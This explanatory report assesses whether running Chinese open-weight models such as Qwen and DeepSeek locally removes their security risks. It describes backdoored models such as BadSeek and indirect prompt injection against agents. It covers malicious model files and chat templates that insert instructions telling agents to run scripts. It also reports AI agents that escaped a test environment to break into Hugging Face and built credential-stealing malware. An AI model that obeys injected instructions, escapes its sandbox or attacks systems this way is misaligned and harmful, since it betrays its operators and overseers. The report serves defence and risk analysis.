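# Whether Running Foreign Open-Weight AI Models Locally Removes Their Security Risks

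## The claim and the parts of a locally run model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and training code private. Several of the most widely used open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Qwen from Alibaba, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Businesses, universities and public bodies in other countries download these models and run them locally, on owned or rented machines that they control, so that no request goes to the developer.

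Defenders of running foreign open-weight models locally argue that it removes the security risk. In its strongest form, their argument is that a downloaded model is a file of numbers that needs no account with its maker and works on a computer disconnected from any network. Nobody in Hangzhou or Beijing can therefore see what a user types into it, alter it after the download or switch it off. This argument combines two claims, that a locally run model cannot leak data and that its maker cannot control it, and one could be true without the other.

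Official sources support the claim about data. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, listed the ability to use a model without sharing data with third parties as a benefit of open weights. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that even major American companies choose Chinese models partly because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), two US House committees that want Chinese models out of federal contract work also accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

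The claim about control is less clear, because "control" has two senses. A developer might send a model instructions while it runs, or might train it beforehand to act a certain way in a situation the developer foresaw. Disconnecting the model from the network blocks instructions but doesn't undo training, which ended before anyone downloaded the file. Most of the serious disagreement is about this second kind of control.

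### What a user downloads and what then runs

The download is a model file or, more often, a folder of files. Weights make up nearly all of its size. Small accompanying files describe the model's structure and list its tokens, the words and pieces of words it divides text into.

A model's files do nothing until a program called an inference engine loads them. Common engines include vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. The engine reads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into tokens and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. This produces a probability for each possible next token. The engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The engine and the weights usually come from different developers, so a company that runs Qwen on vLLM is trusting both Alibaba, which made the weights, and the programmers who wrote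 vLLM.

Most operators add a system prompt before the user's request. This is a set of standing instructions that often includes the name of the company using the model. Many also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as their own customer calls. A fine-tuned model that someone publishes again is called a derivative.

A model outputs only text, which cannot by itself delete a file or send a message. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox through a program called a harness. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the error message goes back to the model as input for the next step. The model's output can therefore cause any action that the harness has permission to take.

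A hosted service, by contrast, sends the user's text through an app or programming interface to a model on the provider's machines. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, examined DeepSeek's phone app for its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). It concluded that the app almost certainly collects everything a user enters and stores it on servers in China, where the authorities can access it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most users of Chinese open-weight models run them locally, though many others still use the apps. In a middle case, an American cloud company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. The user's text then goes to the cloud company, which the user has to trust, but not to the model's maker.

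### Backdoors, triggers and hijacked agents

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called its trigger. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, from early 2025, gives an example from research at the American company Anthropic: a model could write secure code most of the time but insert subtle flaws when particular organisations use it. The trigger here is the customer's identity, which a company name in the system prompt would reveal. Another backdoor's trigger might be a date or a topic. A model that writes flawed code for everybody has a defect, not a backdoor. This difference matters for testing because a defect shows up in ordinary use, while a backdoor may never do so.

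In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. This does not require a backdoor. For example, a stranger might send an e-mail with white text on a white background that tells a mail-sorting agent to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the model treats this text as its user's request and writes the command, the harness sends the invoices. The stranger does not need any connection to the company that trained the model. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

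### Foreign origin and the scale of use

A model's foreign origin raises concern because its maker may have to take direction from a rival of the user's government. NÚKIB thought it highly likely that the Chinese state would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work.

Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main public repository for open models, found in a spring report that, by its own count, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than those of any other country (Hugging Face, 2026). Its August figures, as relayed in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), give Qwen about 2.045 billion downloads from the site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads "in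 the past six months", but CCPIT describes the same 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the Hugging Face figures better.

Downloads are a poor measure of serious use. A server that fetches the same file each time it restarts adds to the count. Small models, those with fewer than a billion weights, account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to the summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and few of them are used to run coding agents.

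Derivatives are better evidence of adoption than downloads, since someone had to choose a base model and build on it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the open-model market through derivatives, downloads and other measures, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, with 180 to 210 added each day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in that period. Alibaba puts the total above 300,000. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22.0% of the 2026 scientific papers that used a single family of models, compared with 1.9% for Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

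The best evidence of companies' use of these models comes from the House committees' investigation, which obtained documents from three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, IANS reported. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but it estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so their use of the models would not have shown up in spending figures.

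The third company, Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. The public learned of the Chinese base only when an independent developer identified it, so customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have been using one without knowing it. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

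### Who holds which position

Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the risk depends on where the model runs and who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model. Some European institutions seem to be acting on a cautious version of this view. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and added that local deployment still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

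Others hold that national origin makes no technical difference. Jason Martin, a researcher at the AI security company HiddenLayer, said in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*: "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it's going to compromise you." On this view, anyone running Qwen or Meta's Llama should check that the file is the one its maker published and test it before use. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, grants that Chinese models could carry backdoors but still advises against sorting models into good and bad by country. He cites a July 2026 intrusion in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack code, so its staff turned to the Chinese model GLM 5.2.

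The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) say the risk lies in the weights themselves. They argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that later versions carry that training into other products with no disclosure of where it came from. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, contends that wide adoption spreads party ideology and security vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) also calls the threats real but opposes a ban.

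These people contradict one another less than they seem to. Sacks is talking about data, while the committees, who concede most of her point, are talking about behaviour. Martin's remark and the example of the selectively insecure coder can both be true, since he reports that nothing in the weights marks them as hostile and the example concerns what a maker could put there. The real disagreement is about how much motive matters. Anyone who trains a model, in any country, could plant a backdoor by the same methods, but the model's origin may have a good deal of bearing on whether its maker would want to. For the committees and CNAS, habits that a model picked up in ordinary training would be enough to create a security risk, even without a backdoor.

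### The Czech exemption

NÚKIB has turned this argument into a rule. Its July 2025 warning told operators of critical and other important Czech information systems to treat DeepSeek's products as a threat rated "High". The warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source language models if their source code is public and the user deploys them locally, with no way to communicate with the company's servers. NÚKIB (2025) announced at the same time that a government ban on DeepSeek products in state administration contained the same exemption.

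That is one official body's answer. Its technical findings cover what the phone app, website and programming interface collect, how badly they protect that data and where they send it. A downloaded model includes none of the three. NÚKIB also recorded that DeepSeek's products distort answers in favour of Chinese political narratives, but it expressly said this was not part of the justification for the warning. The exemption therefore supports the assertion about data but has little bearing on the one about control. The condition about source code is also an odd fit. Reviewers can read the code that runs a model, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read line by line.

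CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of Masaryk University in Brno, points out that even a local installation can send web requests, and so leak data, unless its operator blocks outside traffic.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

An analysis of how the software works can establish what a file of model weights and an inference engine can do on a network, regardless of what anyone in China intends. That analysis applies only to the set-up it describes, and adding a harness changes the set-up. Records of malicious model files and of flaws in inference engines show what has already gone wrong on users' own machines, and whether the model's country of origin played any part.

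Experiments in which researchers plant backdoors can show that a hidden behaviour is feasible and how well it survives further training, but not that any company has shipped one. Finding that out requires testing released models. Such tests measure how Qwen or DeepSeek responds to coding tasks, hidden instructions or political questions, and running the same tests on American models can show whether a weakness is peculiar to the Chinese ones. But a model with a backdoor will appear clean if the test never includes the trigger.

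Only experiments on human readers can show whether slanted answers change people's minds. Inspecting the weights is the only approach that might find a backdoor without first guessing its trigger. The closer it comes to doing so, the more reassurance people can take from a search that found nothing.

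## What the software design implies about leaks and remote control

Suppose an engineer at a bank runs Qwen on one of the bank's machines. She pastes in ten customers' loan records and asks for a web page that shows customers what they owe. Whether those records can leave the bank depends on how the software running the model produces its answer and what happens to it afterwards.

### From text to tokens and back

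Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the vLLM engine generates an answer one token at a time. On each pass, the model's weights produce a score for every possible next token, and the engine converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token, the answer reaches a length limit, or the answer contains a stop phrase the operator chose.

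Apart from the operator's settings, each new token depends only on the weights, the text so far and a random draw. The maker fixed the weights before the download. It cannot send in a message while the generation loop runs, and no step in the loop sends one out. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Karpathy trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python with no outside packages, so a programmer can read the basic procedure in full. vLLM is far larger, but its core also works offline, and a separate layer of software answers requests over a network.

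Producing an answer doesn't change the weights. The loan records pass through the machine's memory and never enter the model file, so someone who later copied the file would learn nothing about them. But fine-tuning on the records would change the weights, and models can repeat parts of what they were trained on. The model also has no clock and no built-in way to detect whose machine it is on, so it can respond to the date or the bank's name only if a person or program has put them into the text.

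The weights file can also be inert. Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing weights, consists of a short header and raw numbers. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading such a file cannot run code on the user's machine. Loading files in some older formats can. The software vendor Kimchi argues that a grid of numbers cannot contact its maker or anyone else. If a deployment sends data over a network, the software that serves the model sends it, and the operator or its provider chooses that software and can inspect it.

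Kimchi is right about the file, but a person or another program receives the model's answer and can act on it. DeepSeek's *Tool Calls* gives developers an example in which a user asks about the weather in Hangzhou. The model returns the name of a function, get_weather, with the location filled in. The developer's program, not the model, runs the function and returns "24℃" as text, which the model uses to write its reply. For the loan records to leak, some other program would have to carry out what the model wrote or send the data independently of the model.

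### The same request in four set-ups

On an isolated chat machine, which has no network connection, the records can leave only if a person takes them. The engineer might print the answer or copy it to a memory stick, a colleague might read the saved chat history, or a thief might take the disk or a backup. An outsider's text can get in only if someone brings it in, perhaps by pasting a customer's letter into the chat or installing a software update. A hostile letter could spoil the answer, but it could not send the records anywhere. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, writes of local models in general that the user's data never leaves the device, a claim that comes closest to being literally true on an isolated machine.

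Most companies want many employees to share one model, so they put it on a networked chat server that staff reach through a browser. This adds several ways for data to leave, most of them unrelated to which model the server runs. The engine vLLM sends usage statistics to its developers by default. The sample record in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the cloud provider, the processor, the graphics card and the type of model, but no prompts, and operators can turn the reporting off. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, another engine, Text Generation Inference, sends a signal every 15 minutes when it runs inside a Docker container, a common way of packaging server software. These examples support the Masaryk University security team's warning that local installations can send web requests, but the requests go to the engines' developers, not to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

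Ollama offers local and cloud models in the same program. The company says it does not see prompts when users run models locally, but it does process text sent to its cloud models. In a copy of its documentation on Mintlify, a cloud model's name differs from the local version's only by the ending "-cloud", so an engineer who typed the wrong name could send the loan records outside the bank without realizing it. A single setting turns off both the cloud models and web search.

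A server that accepts requests can also receive them from outsiders. Operators can require a secret key, but according to vLLM's *Security* the key protects only some of the server's functions, and anyone who can reach the rest can use or pause the model without one. When an operator spreads a large model over several machines, the traffic between them is unencrypted by default, so an intruder on that network could read it. The server can also fetch an image from a web address in a request. This brings in outside content, and an attacker could misuse it to reach other machines inside the bank. Data can also leak through the employee's browser if the chat page automatically loads images from addresses in the model's answer, because an address can itself contain data. Outsiders' text can reach the model through fetched images, search results, and documents that employees paste in.

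With a coding assistant, the engineer publishes the page that the model wrote. The most ordinary leak would be the ten real records, left in the page as sample data without anyone noticing. A planted leak could expose much more, since the page will run in customers' browsers and handle every customer's balance. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, from early 2025, describes retraining a small Qwen coding model to add a script from an outside address to the web pages it wrote. The retraining took fewer than 100 example prompts and half an hour on one graphics card, and the resulting model was named BadSeek. On the bank's page, such a script could read a customer's balance and send it away from the customer's own computer. Generating the page on a machine with no network connection would not prevent this, because the code leaves that machine when the engineer publishes it.

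BadSeek's author points out that a planted flaw can be as small as one wrong letter in a software package's name, which a reviewer may be less likely to notice than a strange address, and that developers often run code to test it before anyone reviews it. Programmers also expose a coding assistant to outsiders' text when they supply bug reports, documentation or other people's code as context. The editor extension that connects the programmer to the model may also send out reports of its own.

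An agent with a command line can build, test and publish the page itself. Data can now leave through anything the harness has permission to do, such as uploading a file, sending an e-mail, copying code to a public site, installing a package or opening a web address. Outside instructions can enter through any web page, file, error message or package description that the agent reads. The model receives the system prompt, the engineer's request and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part came from. Only the model's training determines how much those markers affect its output. A stranger's text can therefore lead the model to write a command, and the model's maker could also have trained it to write one unprompted.

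### What local running removes

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. Wiz only listed its contents and told DeepSeek, which secured the database before Wiz published its findings, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds*.

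A bank that ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights that month had no data in those logs. It also avoided the hosted service's other data collection, which covers prompts, uploaded files, internet addresses and typing rhythm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. Its staff also did not use the login page, where security researchers found code that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company that US authorities have barred from operating in the United States (Fortune, 2025).

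The exposed database resulted from carelessness, and a provider in any country could make the same mistake. Companies also want to keep their data from providers outside China. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models while the two American developers argue over policies of keeping no customer data.

Running a model locally moves the logs to the operator, who may not protect them any better. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for exposed servers running the engine llama.cpp. It found about 400 at any one time, and 117 of them let anyone read the latest prompts through a function that llama.cpp's developers advise against enabling on working servers. Most of the 117 were idle or in testing, with 50 showing the same stock physics question and 44 showing no prompt. UpGuard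 saw no corporate data, but in 24 hours it collected 952 different messages from two servers running role-play chatbots, whose users probably assumed they had more privacy. At the time of its report, UpGuard also counted around 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, even though Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine.

Running a model locally also prevents the provider from changing it without the operator's knowledge. The provider of a hosted model can retrain or replace it at any time, and customers may notice only that the answers differ. A downloaded file stays the same, and an operator can confirm this by comparing its digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier. This protection is lost if the server fetches the newest version each time it restarts. It also doesn't cover the engine that runs the model. Ollama, for example, downloads its own updates automatically on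 Mac and Windows and applies them when the user restarts the program.

Finally, nobody can withdraw access to a copy the operator already has. The clearest recent example of withdrawal came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to the Chinese commentator 王 (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*. 王 argues that companies such as Cursor and the legal AI firm Harvey moved to Chinese open models because they feared a shutdown like this, and because a supplier can change its prices and terms at will.

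The maker of an open-weight model keeps some legal and commercial influence. It can stop publishing new versions, and it can attach conditions to the licence. For example, 王 writes that products using Kimi K2.5 must display its name if they have over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. But enforcing a licence takes a negotiation or a lawsuit, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

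### Control without a connection

Alibaba cannot type instructions into the bank's server, but it did choose the model's weights. A second BadSeek demonstration showed how that choice can give a developer remote control over a model's decisions. The model sorted e-mails into safe and fraudulent, and it marked any message from its creator's web domain as safe, however malicious. If a company used such a model as its mail filter, the creator could get malicious e-mails past it from anywhere by sending them from that domain.

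Operators can limit what a model can do with its output by restricting its answers to a fixed list, which vLLM supports. Before choosing each token, the engine sets the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity, so the model can never produce it. A mail filter restricted to the words "safe" and "fraudulent" could not write out a customer's loan record or a command, though it could still let the wrong e-mail through.

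Stealing data and causing damage therefore call for different defences. An outsider can steal the loan records only if they are in the model's text or within its tools' reach, and if there is a way to send them out. Sabotage doesn't require sending anything out. BadSeek's author imagines an American intelligence agency planting a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. Most users notice nothing, but the model causes damage when a foreign adversary installs it in an isolated military or industrial system. The author compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran. Disconnecting the system would not prevent such an attack. The scenario is speculative, and the author adds that nobody knows whether models like DeepSeek R1 contain backdoors.

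A model's maker can train it to respond reliably to a chosen phrase, while other outsiders who want to steer it have to find wording that happens to work. Operators can remove some possible triggers, for instance by leaving the date and the company's name out of the system prompt, but they cannot remove all of them, because the trigger might be the kind of work they want the model to do.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis makes a similar distinction in an article summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek*. He argues that hosting DeepSeek oneself ends the flow of data across borders but leaves weaknesses in the weights, including susceptibility to misuse and a tendency to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

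### Networks that are only partly closed

Disconnecting an agent from every network would stop it from sending data out, but would also stop it from installing packages, looking up documentation or reaching the company's other systems. Operators who want those functions leave some connections open, and a partial block gives less protection than it may seem to.

A common gap in firewalls is that they filter traffic in only one direction. vLLM's developers advise operators to block all incoming connections except those to the port where the server takes requests. This keeps strangers away from the server but doesn't stop a command from sending data out. Lists of approved sites have gaps too. vLLM can restrict the server to named sites for images, and its developers suggest refusing redirects as well, since an approved site could redirect the request to an unlisted one. Their example list includes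 GitHub, where anyone can publish, so an approved site may still supply a stranger's text. In an October experiment described in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) of the software company JFrog found that a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running an agent's commands, can leak data if it still allows name lookups, the queries that translate web addresses into numerical ones.

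The Czech exemption for locally run DeepSeek models applies only if the models cannot communicate with the company's servers. An operator could meet that condition by blocking only DeepSeek's addresses, but a planted script or a hijacked agent could send data to any address. It would be safer to block every connection, including name lookups, and then open only those the task needs. The bank's engineer can also take the simpler precaution of giving the agent ten invented customers and keeping the real records out of its reach, so that the agent has no customer data to leak while it builds the page.

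## Malicious model files and flaws in the programs that load them

Many model downloads contain more than raw numbers, and some can start a program on the computer that loads them. This program doesn't need a harness, has all the permissions of the user's account, and can run before the model produces its first token.

### Pickle files

Many developers have saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Some of these instructions tell Python to call a named function, because it has no other way to rebuild certain objects. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with the model, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands. Anyone who loads the file then runs the attacker's command.

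In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a popular library for building models whose traditional file format is a compressed pickle. One of the models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. The connection led to a South Korean research network, and the page of a near-identical model told people not to download it. JFrog took these as signs that the uploaders might be researchers. JFrog also let the payload connect from a decoy machine holding fake secrets, but no commands arrived before the connection dropped a day later. However, users complained that another model from one of the same accounts carried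 a dangerous payload, which JFrog took as a sign that people had fallen victim to it.

A year later, on 6 February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced two more malicious models, which exploited a weakness in Hugging Face's scanner. Because Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, a file can run its payload first and then break. The scanner, Picklescan, checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it stopped at the error and missed the payload. ReversingLabs reproduced the failure by adding one byte to a harmless test file. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and repaired the scanner. However, Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* judged from screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. They may not have harmed anyone, because their unusual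 compression stopped PyTorch's standard loading command from opening them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method.

Other finds contained working malware. Rapid7, another security company, described PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-access programs when a user loaded them. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles) describes a model presented as DeepSeek's next release that installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The file format showed that the model was fake, because DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), a March 2026 report by an independent researcher, describes a "Qwen2" that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no weights.

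Safetensors prevents this kind of attack because the format has no instruction for calling a function. PyTorch also offers a restricted loading mode, which accepts only a short list of functions that a model needs. But according to CVE-2025-32434, a public vulnerability record from April 2025, a file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default.

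Neither measure affects what a model does once it is running. Weights with a backdoor would load from a safetensors file without incident.

### Code that comes with the model

A model repository, the page on a hub that holds a model's files, can also contain Python code. Developers add it when Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, does not yet support a model's design. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The practice extends beyond Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined it on five hubs, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

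In September 2026 an attacker began using this setting to take over servers with graphics cards. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. If the user had allowed bundled code, it ran before any weights loaded and installed a cryptominer, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. The most popular repository contained no model. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first set of accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

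ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report of another campaign, carried out by an AI attack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On 24 November 2026, the agent published a fake Llama model with bundled code that collected passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the agent's account that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

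The fake Llama sent the keys it stole to a repository on Hugging Face itself. A company that blocks all outside connections except those to Hugging Face, so that its servers can download models, would have let the keys through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers to download from the site but not upload to it.

Turning trust_remote_code off should stop both of these attacks, but the setting didn't work in some versions of Transformers. On 4 June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code even with the setting off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026) and exposed even organisations that followed Hugging Face's security advice (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). Three flaws that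 bypassed the same kind of safeguard in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, became public the next month (Mascellino, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, 2026).

Some genuine releases need the setting on. Moonshot's deployment instructions for Kimi K2, for example, told operators to enable it, which meant running Moonshot's own Python code with the server's permissions. This would be the easiest way for a foreign developer to attack a machine as it loads a model. But malicious code would be hard to hide there, because anyone can read the files and many engineers have reason to, and it would carry the company's name. An operator can read the files once, save that exact version and refuse later changes.

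### Chat templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files

People who run models on a laptop or a single server often download a GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama use. The file contains everything needed to run the model, including a chat template, a small program that assembles the system prompt, the user's messages and the markers between them into the text that the model reads. Whoever writes the template can add sentences to that text without the user seeing them in the chat window.

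Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

Three of the models targeted agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for agents with command-line access to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), so almost any user would have triggered it eventually. The trigger and the instruction were in plain text in the template, where a reviewer could read them. The weights played no part, although the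 behavior looks like a backdoor from the outside.

The other two models carried a Windows remote-access program after the weights. Engines read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignored the extra bytes. On 26 November the uploader changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run that unpacked the hidden program. A server that fetches the newest version whenever it restarts would have received the change automatically. A user who had saved the earlier version would have had the malware on disk, but not the changed template that prompted them to unpack it.

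The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end, but models in that format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, which an attacker can alter in the same way. Düzgün notes that Fogel and colleagues (2026) had already tested malicious templates on 18 models and four inference engines in the laboratory. The fake Llama from the AI agent included a template designed to break out of the template system and run code directly. Transformers blocks this, but servers that process templates without the same protection do not.

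### Flaws in inference engines and servers left open

Even a file with no code in it can exploit flaws in the program that reads it. A GGUF file lists the length of each of its parts, and the program copies each part into memory it has set aside. If the program relies on a false length, it writes past the end of that space and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who controls the overwritten bytes can sometimes make the program run their own code. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-49847 describes such an error in llama.cpp. When the program loaded the model's list of tokens, a very large length passed the check meant to catch it. CVE-2025-0317 describes a milder error in Ollama, where a malformed GGUF file made the program divide by zero and crash.

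Attackers can exploit other flaws by connecting to the server, without its operator loading a malicious model. In CVE-2025-32444, vLLM accepted pickled data from other machines without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach the right port could run commands on the server. The flaw was in vLLM's code for connecting to Mooncake, Moonshot's system for sharing work between machines, and affected only servers that used the two together. In 2024, Wiz found that anyone who could reach an unpatched Ollama server could run code on it by making it download a specially prepared model that overwrote files on the server.

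Flaws like these increase the risk from the exposed servers that UpGuard found, and Ollama requires no password by default. An intruder who exploited such a flaw could not only read prompts but also steal other files on the machine or use the machine to reach the rest of the company's network.

Customers of a hosted service do not carry this risk, because the provider runs the engine, installs the patches and watches the logs. If the provider fails at this, as DeepSeek did when it left a database open, customers can lose the data they sent but not control of their own servers. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, writes that organisations hosting open-weight models are fully responsible for server security, patching and protection against intrusion. A small firm that moves from a hosted American model to a local Chinese one might therefore become easier to break into,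 though not because the model is Chinese, since running Meta's Llama locally would expose it to the same flaws.

### Who made the malicious files

Nine of the finds described above involved malicious files on model hubs. JFrog reported two, in 2024 and November 2026, and ReversingLabs, Rapid7, Peles, halaali198, Pluto Security and Düzgün reported one each. HiddenLayer reported the ninth in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In May, an account copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines.

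None of the nine traces a malicious file to the developer of an established model, Chinese or otherwise. The files came from third-party accounts, and most of the identifiable fakes used a better-known developer's name.

Of the nine cases, only Pluto Security's has a suspected Chinese link. Pluto Security attributes the fake Qwen2 models to a Chinese-speaking criminal who wanted money, based on comments in simplified Chinese, control servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity. Antipov adds that nobody has firmly identified the person. Even if the attribution is right, the person was impersonating Alibaba, on a Chinese hub as well as an American one.

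The popularity of Chinese models adds some risk, because impostors choose names that people search for. HiddenLayer found a similar malicious script in six more repositories, all from one account, and four of them used the names of Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM. Someone looking for a Chinese model may come across more fakes than someone looking for an obscure American one. Checking the account name would have exposed most of the fakes.

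Conversions are harder to judge. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers shrink them, convert them to GGUF or remove the refusals. A user who wants a version that fits on a laptop often has to trust one of these volunteers as well as the developer. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a demonstration in which HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to compromise an automatic process for converting models to safetensors, so even a file in this safer format may contain weights that were altered during conversion.

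Even model files in an official account could be altered by someone who breaks into the hub that hosts them. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

No developer is known to have planted a loading attack in its own model files, which is fairly good evidence that the official files don't contain one. The official Qwen and DeepSeek repositories are among the most downloaded in the world, and anyone can open the files where hostile code would sit. Its discovery would also ruin the company that put it there. This evidence is not proof, because the payloads described above were missed. It also doesn't apply to the weights, where a planted behaviour would leave no readable code.

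### What scans miss and what the counts measure

Hugging Face scans uploads, but JFrog reported in 2024 that the platform labelled suspicious pickle files "unsafe" and still let people download them. The scanner Picklescan checks files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions missing from that list that could run code. Hugging Face has since worked with JFrog and Wiz to improve its scanning, according to The Next Web (2026).

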